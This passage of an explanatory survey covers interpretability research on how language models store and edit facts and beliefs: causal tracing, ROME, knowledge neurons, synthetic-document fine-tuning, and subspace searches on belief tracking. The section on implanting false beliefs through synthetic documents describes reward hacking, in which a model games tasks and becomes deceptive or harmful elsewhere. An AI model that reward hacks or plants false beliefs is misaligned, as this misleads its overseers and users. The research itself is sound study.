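Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers, which is expected just before the model writes its answer.

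The effect at the subject's name came mostly from feed-forward layers. Restoring their outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers also restored activations while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring them in higher layers still worked. The middle feed-forward layers therefore seem to add something the answer depends on.

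Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorized about it, which attention heads later copy to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. Tracing alone could not show whether the middle feed-forward weights store facts, because it finds information in activations, and an activation at layer 15 contains the outputs of all earlier layers. The researchers had to change those weights to find out.

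### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the second matrix *W* of a feed-forward layer as a memory. The matrix's input vector is a key that identifies the subject, and its output vector is a value that contains information about the subject. (These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads.) To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers need a key for the Space Needle and a value that makes the model output "Paris".

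They obtain the key *k*\* by averaging the vectors that enter the matrix at the end of "Space Needle" in 50 short random contexts. They then search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that token. The search penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays the same. Finally, they replace *W* with

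$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* cancels the fraction and gives exactly *v*\*. For another subject with key *k*, the output changes by the same difference, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, multiplied by

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

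If this ratio is 0.02, the other subject receives 2% of the change. The formula minimizes the total disturbance to existing key-value pairs. The edit has rank one because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

The researchers tested the method on CounterFact, their collection of false facts. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of figures show how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The last shows how often it still preferred the correct answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

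| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, rewordings | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing "knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The edits also affected longer texts that the model generated. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with a fellow physician and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits generalized best when made at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that those layers store facts.

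### Where a fact passes and where an edit works

The match held for averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether it also held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact and each of nine layers, they measured the tracing effect around that layer and then used ROME to insert a false answer there. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

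If tracing shows where to edit a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is strongest. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

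One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in an artificial task that used the same noisy input as causal tracing.

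The two methods can disagree because tracing measures where information passes during recall, while editing shows where a change in the weights is enough to alter the answer. Suppose the weights in layer 16 supply "Seattle". An edit in layer 6 could add a vector toward "Paris" that stays in the residual stream and outweighs what layer 16 adds. The model would then answer "Paris" even though the weights that supply "Seattle" had not changed, and a researcher who took the successful edit as proof of location would pick the wrong layer.

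Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing reveals where representations contain factual information. But their result undermines the common practice of confirming a fact's location by editing it there. It also leaves unexplained why an edit can work at so many depths, even though later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones.

Causal tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such methods, tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. Other facts showed similar variation, though the layers tended to fall in the same broad region of the network. The model presumably doesn't have a separate belief about the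 tower for each wording, so the differences probably reflect how it retrieves the fact.

### Recall in several steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J retrieve facts, using about 1,200 prompts for each model. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They blocked the last token from attending to particular earlier tokens over several layers at a time. Blocking the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which specify the relation (here, ownership), reduced it by 35% to 45% when done at earlier layers.

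"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" describes recall as three steps. Early feed-forward layers first add many facts about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, such as ownership, then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads use the relation to extract the relevant fact from the subject's vector.

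To test the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues applied the model's output step to the subject's vector at different layers and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. This method is approximate, particularly in early layers. By the upper layers, nearly half of these tokens were words associated with the subject. Removing the contributions of early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88% in GPT-2 XL, while removing attention's contributions reduced it by less than 30%.

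The attention heads then do more than copy the answer from the subject's vector. Just before extraction, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens that the researchers could read from that vector. It ranked first in the attention output at some layer in 68.2% of prompts, and in the feed-forward output in 31.3%. In about 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked the subject to that answer. Attention weights therefore seem to hold some factual information, as feed-forward weights do. This fits the earlier finding by Lv and colleagues that one head could produce some capitals from the names of countries.

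The roles of feed-forward and attention layers also differ between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early feed-forward layers have a key role in GPT models, but Qwen models concentrate factual associations more in attention. A location found in GPT-2 may therefore be little help in finding where a different architecture stores facts.

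Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked more closely at the enrichment step in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for instance, both models should answer "German". The researchers let only some layers process Merkel's name and gave the others activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. They then searched for a set of layers that they could not reduce further and that still produced "German".

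These paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors as a step. Many skipped layers, including 79% of the paths in Qwen. For about 80% of the facts in each model, the researchers also found an alternative path, which was usually longer and ended deeper in the network. The researchers acknowledge that these alternatives might play no part in ordinary recall, since they appeared only when the researchers interfered with the model.

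These results suggest an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If recall requires several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, even if the information is stored elsewhere. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026), which compares memory research on brains and language models, makes the similar point that a component with a strong causal effect may be an important step in a distributed process without storing the whole fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for neurons tied to one person or thing across many questions and tests whether they provide access to facts about it. Such a neuron could be essential to recalling where Merkel was born without containing the name of the city.

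### What an edit has to change

The most specific claim about storage is the knowledge neuron thesis, proposed by Dai and colleagues, that a fact such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" depends on a few feed-forward neurons, typically two to five. They identified these neurons by estimating how much each one's activation contributed to the model's answer. Suppressing them made the answer less probable.

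Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In the model BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". The method located these grammatical patterns about as precisely as it located facts. Suppressing the plural neuron also made the word "scattered" less likely, which can describe a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones. The neuron therefore seems to track both a grammatical rule and which words tend to occur together.

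Suppressing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. Editing knowledge neurons to change facts succeeded in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. The comparison with grammar does not establish this by itself, because the same layers could store both facts and grammar. Their tests of what happens after an edit are better evidence.

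Researchers used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They also edited the model to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist when the prompt said "tooth pain". In their quantitative tests, ROME changed the targeted answer in more than 96% of cases but did much worse on synonyms and reversed statements.

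Edits also often fail to carry over to a fact's implications. Niu and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues in which an edit changes where the software engineer Watts Humphrey went to university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that he studied in Boston instead of Dublin. Editing methods passed about 90% of tests that simply reworded the edited fact, but only about 50% of tests of implications like this one.

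An edit should count as a change of belief if the new fact takes over the role the old one played. The model's performance before the edit is a fair baseline. If the unedited model treated a sentence the same way whether it said "toothache" or "tooth pain", the edited model should too, since both versions express the same proposition. It should also update the implications it previously drew reliably, such as the city where someone studied. It need not update every distant consequence, since people don't do that either.

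The same baseline helps with reversed statements. Meng and colleagues had already noted that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reversed sentence, so changing both takes two edits. If a model could complete a fact in only one direction before an edit, changing that direction replaces the whole belief. GPT-2 XL could complete the sentence about Ottawa and Canada in both directions, so the edit that named Rome left part of the old belief in place.

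Recent studies suggest that edits often leave the old fact in the network. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT, a related method that spreads an edit over several layers, work by making the model attend too strongly to the edited subject. This keeps it from producing the original fact. A small set of changes learned from a few edits could recover the original answers for other edited facts. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a way to recover the old facts through prompts alone.

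Recovering the old fact does not by itself show that the model still believes it. People can remember what they used to believe, and a model has to store a mistaken theory to know about it. The old fact undermines the edit if it still guides answers to ordinary questions, as it did with tooth pain. It could also return later. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) finds that edited facts survive further training less well than facts from pretraining, perhaps because edits are concentrated in one layer while ordinary knowledge is spread over several.

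### Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

Another approach is to train the model on evidence for a claim, without choosing in advance which weights to change. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a more recent method for editing weights directly. The experiments mostly used Llama 3.3 70B, and the fine-tuning used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim and the same number of ordinary web pages.

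One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how deeply the model believed it, the researchers examined three things:

- Generality: whether the model used the claim in tasks that did not ask about it, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: whether it kept the claim after being told that its training had included something false, or when another model argued against it over four turns.
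- Internal representation: whether probes read the claim as true and the original fact as false.

Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompting was good at making models use a claim in related tasks, but the models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Synthetic documents did well on both, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Reasoning longer before answering made little difference to a version of Qwen3 trained on six of the claims.

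The probe results depended on how demanding the test was. A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most claims as true whether they came from synthetic documents or from a prompt. Since prompted models often stopped asserting the claims under pressure, passing this test does not show that a model has a lasting belief. The probe may detect only that the model is temporarily treating the claim as true, as it would if it accepted the claim for the sake of the conversation.

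For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes to separate false facts from true ones, including 20 facts they had not implanted, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They could not distinguish real knowledge from any of the false claims about events after the model's training data ended, or from three of the five about recent events before that cutoff.

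Detecting a difference does not show that the model disbelieves a claim. The probe could be picking up traces of the synthetic documents' wording, since they used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages. Even so, plausible claims implanted by fine-tuning on these documents meet the standard for a change of belief much better than direct edits do. But fine-tuning places few restrictions on which weights change, so it gives the least evidence of where the belief is stored.

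Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, kept the individual claim out of the weights. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a new fact in that part and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

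This model's weights contain a general disposition to take whatever appears in that part of the prompt as true, but not the new fact itself, so the belief depends on both the weights and the prompt. The belief held up less well under challenge than one trained in separately. Sutradhar and Roger also decoded words from the middle layers and found far fewer terms such as "false" and "incorrect" than in the original model given the same claims. However, training in each claim separately made models worse at telling real entities from invented ones.

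A belief implanted in a model can pass behavioral tests and still fail to shape what the model learns later. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examined this using reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it, for instance by ending a program before any tests run. Models that learn to reward hack can become deceptive or harmful in unrelated situations, but telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting can prevent that. Jose and Stastny asked whether implanting that view beforehand would have the same effect.

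Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then approved of reward hacking, applied this view in related contexts and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its scores for misaligned behavior ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Implanting the view did not prevent misaligned behavior, and the documents may have strengthened the link between hacking and bad behavior.

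In a second experiment, the documents associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a link that the original model did not seem to make. After learning to hack, the model trained on these documents judged actions by their consequences more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create new associations that affect later learning, but do not easily override old ones. They tested only one model and one training environment, and the view that failed to take hold was a judgment about acceptable conduct. A claim about baking temperatures has fewer established associations to overcome, so it might shape later learning more reliably.

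## Beliefs assembled from several parts of the network

A model goes through several steps to recall a fact from its weights, and it also goes through several steps to work out what a character in a story believes. Researchers have traced this second process in unusual detail. Stories are useful for this because researchers can set the facts and a character's beliefs separately, and so know the correct answer to questions about each. If a prompt says that Anna believes a cup is blue although it is really red, a capable model answers "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what color it really is.

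In such an experiment, the model ascribes a belief to Anna. If the model believes anything itself, it believes that Anna thinks the cup is blue. The experiments therefore show how a network stores and retrieves the content of a belief and keeps it separate from what it treats as fact. They do not directly show where the model stores its own view about the capital of France.

### Searching for a subspace

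The main method for such experiments is distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Researchers start with a hypothesis about the steps a network takes to solve a task. They then search its activations for a subspace that plays the role of one of those steps. To test a subspace, they swap its contents between two runs:

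$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + U U^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here *h*<sub>base</sub> is an activation from the run to be changed, and *h*<sub>source</sub> is the activation at the same place in a run on another text. The columns of *U* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a subspace. The result *h′* matches the source activation inside that subspace and the base activation outside it. If *U* had as many columns as the activation has dimensions, this would be ordinary patching of the whole vector, but *U* usually has far fewer.

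Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only *U*, so that after the swap the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. For example, if the base text says that Anna believes the cup is blue and the source text says red, the answer about Anna should change to "red". The researchers then test the subspace on new pairs of texts. If the answer changes as predicted in 90 of 100 pairs, the subspace has an interchange accuracy of 0.9.

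A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues' paper shows why researchers search for directions instead of single neurons. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the units are −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is "false". Suppose a researcher wants to change only the first input to 1, using activations from a run on (1, 1), where the units are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first unit gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer is still "false". Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) changes the units to 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true". Neither unit carries the first input alone, but a direction across both does.

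Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to BERT, an early language model, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. They found a subspace that seemed to carry the relation between "taxi" and "car", with perfect interchange accuracy. But they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, one identifying each word. The subspace represented the two words separately, and later layers could compute the relation from them. Similarly, a subspace that seems to carry a belief could contain only the information that later layers would use to compute it.

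### Looking back through a story

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what characters in short stories believe. In a story of this kind, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other has done. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

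The model answers "coffee", and the researchers' experiments suggest that it gets there in four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the names and objects contain *ordering IDs*, which record only the order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the bottle is the first object and the cup the second.
2. Attention heads copy the IDs for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they join an ID that marks coffee as the second drink. The three IDs are together there in layers 33 to 38. The IDs for Bob and the bottle go to "beer" in the same way.
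3. By layer 34, the IDs of the character and object in the question have reached the last token of the prompt. Attention heads use them as a pointer to find the drink with matching IDs, and bring back that drink's own ID, "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, heads use this ID to look back once more and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. They suggest that the mechanism is useful because a model processes a story before the questions about it. The model can store labeled information at earlier tokens and retrieve what each question requires.

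The most striking evidence comes from a second story, in which Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of this story into the model's run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, as expected if the vector already contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the right answer for either story. On the lookback account, this happened because the copied vector contained "first drink", which leads to tea in the second story but to beer in the original.

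Another experiment changed the IDs at the names and objects. This alone did not change the answer, because the pointer and the labels at the drinks changed together and still matched. When the researchers also kept the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model answered "beer". This pattern is hard to explain without some process that matches labels. The subspaces involved were also small. In an earlier preprint, Prakash and colleagues reported that the one for the labels at the drinks had 14 dimensions, out of 8,192 in this model's residual stream. They found it by selecting from a fixed set of directions, using a method related to distributed alignment search.

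So far, the model has not needed a concept of belief, because "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" Other stories test this better because they specify whether Bob can see what Carla does. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee" if he can see her actions and "unknown" if he cannot.

The researchers took activations from stories where one character could see the other and copied them into stories where the character could not. Replacing the activations at the sentence about who can see whom made the model answer with the drink instead of "unknown" in layers 10 to 23. Replacing them at the question and answer tokens had this effect after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked alone, but making both did. This suggests another lookback, in which information at the two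 places has to match. Because the stories have only two characters, they cannot show exactly what the model retrieves, though the results are consistent with the ID of the character being watched.

Prakash and colleagues found similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. In all these models, the vector at "coffee" comes closest to representing Carla's belief on its own, since it links her, the cup and the drink. But it identifies Carla and the cup only by their order of appearance, and the model needs two retrievals to turn the link into an answer.

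### What is believed and whose view it is

The vector that represents "blue" could also mark it as someone's belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* with prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They randomized the order of the two statements so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last color mentioned.

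Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controlled answers about Anna's belief. They then used the same subspace, without retraining it, on questions about reality. It had 87% to 95% of the effect it had on the questions it was trained for, although a subspace that marked "blue" as a belief should have had little effect. A subspace trained on questions about reality also transferred to questions about belief, while a random subspace had an effect of about 3%. They call the subspace a *value slot* because it carries the color without marking whose view it is.

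The finding held at five layers, from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. It also held with reworded example prompts and with materials instead of colors. However, in layers 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the color's token could tell with perfect accuracy whether the color came from the statement about Anna or the one about reality. This is expected, since "Anna believes" comes just before the color in one of the statements, but the information lies outside the subspace that controls the answer.

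Steele and colleagues found the signal that determines whether the model answers "blue" or "red" at the last token of the question. The model normally completes an unfinished sentence such as "The cup is" with the real color, red. When the researchers inserted a small part of the activation from an unrelated prompt, such as one in which Ben believes that a box is green, the model answered "blue", Anna's color, in every test case. If the inserted part carried a color, the model should have answered "green". Conversely, inserting a part taken from a statement about reality made the model give the real color when it would otherwise have given Anna's.

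Steele and colleagues call such a subspace a *router*. The routers for belief and for reality are nearly perpendicular, and neither does much of the other's job:

| Model | Value slot: effect on the other kind of question | Router: largest effect in the other's role |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 16% |

All numbers are percentages of the subspace's effect in its own role. Before testing Mistral and OLMo, the researchers decided to count two routers as separate only if each router's effect in the other's role stayed below 30%.

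They also compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model has to infer. In some stories, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing which painter Carol sees changed the answer about her belief in 99% of cases. A stated belief stayed the same when the researchers added a sentence about what the character could see. Yet a subspace trained on one kind of belief also controlled the other, with 74% to 97% of its full effect in models without instruction tuning. The model thus seems to reach a similar state in two ways. The lookback that Prakash and colleagues describe could account for the inferred beliefs. The overlap was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a subspace trained on stated beliefs had only 47% of its full effect on inferred ones.

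These experiments used a small set of sentence templates in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In one control, the researchers inserted a belief signal into questions that already ask about belief. This should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of the Qwen models' answers, which the researchers attribute to slightly unnatural activations.

A more basic worry is that the value slot might carry only the color the model is about to write. The researchers describe the swap as happening when the model answers, and a state that encoded the next word would affect both kinds of question equally. The results from a quarter of the way through the layers make this less likely, because the answer reached the last token only late in the network, at least in Prakash and colleagues' experiments.

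### From Anna's beliefs to the model's

Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states is a belief. In their experiment, the model's answer about reality comes closest to a belief of its own, since it treats "red" as a fact. But the text supplies that fact, and the model might accept it only for the sake of the story. The experiment also does not cover facts stored in the weights. When a prompt asks for the capital of France, usually no earlier token contains the answer for the model to look back to.

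The lookback mechanism may apply better to what a model learns during a conversation. When a user mentions that her company has moved to Lyon, the model has to link the company to the city and find that link again when a question requires it, much as it did with Carla's coffee.

The separation between the slot and the router may also be relevant to the model's own beliefs. These models represent the content and the point of view in different subspaces at different tokens, much as Chalmers separates a proposition from a system's attitude to it. If models represent their own beliefs similarly, a researcher who changed only the content would see the same effect whether the model believed it, imagined it or ascribed it to someone else.

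This also suggests that truth directions might mark what is true from the point of view the text has established, which may differ from what the model itself believes. That would fit Slocum and colleagues' finding that a standard truth probe classified most false claims as true even when the claims came only from a prompt.

### Subspaces the model does not use

A search through thousands of dimensions can find a subspace that produces the predicted answers although the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that simply outputs its input *x*. It has three hidden units:

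$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit changes with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input, so the third alone determines the output. For an input of 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher swaps the activation from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between the first two units. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap appears completely successful because the output matches that of the second run. But it worked by using variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one, and the third unit still has its old value.

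They found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Distributed alignment search found a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Swapping the layer's activation along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Replacing the layer's entire activation did not reduce the preference, which suggests that the layer does not normally carry this information.

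To check, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, and the effect fell from 47% to 14%. When they did the same with a direction in the residual stream, most of the effect remained, so that direction was probably genuine. Feed-forward layers are especially prone to the problem. In GPT-2 small, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions in the middle of such a layer have no effect on its output.

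Dormant pathways may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing did not locate them. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along a single direction has approximately the same effect as a rank-one weight edit like ROME's. Such an edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the edited layer doesn't store the fact.

Wu and colleagues dispute how serious the problem is. They replied that a genuine representation may partly overlap with dimensions that later layers ignore, so such an overlap does not prove that a subspace is an artifact. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between illusory and genuine directions is artificial in their three-unit example, because describing the same network with rotated axes makes the "illusory" direction the one the network uses to compute its output. They think this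 defense is weaker in real transformers, where the new axes would have to mix activations from different components.

Distributed alignment search is normally restricted to linear maps, although the underlying theory doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm. They also found non-linear maps that achieved 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. A map this flexible can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives another reason to prefer linear maps. It reports no known case in which a large pretrained language model represents such a variable non-linearly, although small networks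 trained on artificial tasks sometimes do.

A search limited to linear maps can also make a model appear to follow a rule it doesn't. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent model should follow, which was to use a singular verb after "man" and a plural verb after "woman". Pythia-1B has directions that distinguish men from women and others that influence whether the next verb is singular or plural. The search linked one direction of each kind, so that swapping the subject's gender changed the verb, as if the model followed the rule.

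In another case, the researchers tested a plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B has a state representing the one carried to the tens when it adds two-digit numbers. They found a subspace that seemed to represent this carry. For example, replacing its contents with those from a sum with no carry should make the model answer 27 + 64 with 81 instead of 91. But when they removed the subspace, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The results in both cases required maps slightly more flexible than the rotations normally used, though the researchers prove that rotations can also create such artifacts under stricter conditions.

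Steele and colleagues guarded against artifacts by using only linear maps with perpendicular directions, testing them on new examples and comparing them with random subspaces. They also argue that an arbitrary fit to belief questions should not work on questions about reality. But a direction that pushed the model toward a certain color would affect answers to both kinds of question, which weakens this argument.

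In their best control, Steele and colleagues remove the routers and change nothing else in the run. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, though its accuracy was lower before the removal. The supposed carrying state failed this kind of test. Steele and colleagues report the test only for the routers, so there is better evidence that the model normally uses the routers than that it normally uses the value slot.

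Sutter, Yao and colleagues suggest examining the geometry of the subspace as a further test. In their artifacts, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For subject-verb agreement, a genuine feature, the two directions could coincide.

### Many copies or one distributed code

Removing part of a network can also be misleading, because other parts may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads, a later layer seemed to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that Pythia-1B often made up for the loss of a single later head, but only partly. So a component can matter in normal use even if removing it has little effect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this could apply to their carrying state.

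Even without self-repair, removing one unit at a time cannot show how a network stores information. Suppose that 100 units together raise the score of the right answer by 10 points, or 0.1 points each. The units might all carry the same message, or each might carry a different fragment, so that the message exists only in the whole pattern. In both cases, removing one unit lowers the score by 0.1 points.

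The two cases differ in rank, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe what the units contribute. Copies all contribute along the same direction, so one direction is enough. A distributed code needs many. To measure the rank, a researcher can remove the whole group, add back an approximation of its contribution that uses only *r* directions, and calculate how much of the damage this repairs:

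$$\text{share restored} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_r}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

*L* is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If removing the group raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.20 and four directions bring it back to 3.01, they restore 95% of the effect.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports this measurement for a 12-layer model designed to be easy to interpret. Many of the model's feed-forward units combine two detectors and are active only when both detectors are. Removing any one of these units typically made almost no difference to the loss, but removing all of them increased it by 0.65, roughly halving the probability that the model typically gives to the right next token.

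In the earliest layer, four directions restored 95% of the effect. The layer performed only a handful of operations, with about 180 units for each, and a single unit could stand in for an operation quite well. In layers 9 and 10, a similar restoration took about 256 directions. Each operation there depended on roughly 15 to 40 units, and no single unit tracked it closely.

In each layer, one pattern accounted for 74% to 90% of the variation in these units' activity, but restoring that pattern alone in layer 10 repaired only 3.7% of the damage. Researchers who look for a belief along the directions in which activations vary most could therefore find something the model hardly uses.

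Simple features of the text were easier to locate. Even in layer 10, a single unit could detect line breaks perfectly. More abstract features were spread across multiple units. For example, a feature for the boundaries between clauses and sentences involved 21 units. A judgment about truth seems closer to these abstract features, but Oskin did not test one, and the results come from a single training run of a model with only 125 million parameters.

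The value slot that Steele and colleagues found may be low-rank, since the versions trained on belief and on reality shared a core of only about three dimensions. A low rank would limit how many directions carry the color, but many heads and feed-forward units could still write to those directions.

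## Beliefs that change as the text goes on

In the stories about Anna and Carla, a sentence or two established what each character believed. In longer texts, evidence builds up gradually, and a sentence near the end can overturn everything before it. A model's weights stay fixed while it processes the text, so any change in its beliefs must be in its activations.

### Updating on one digit at a time

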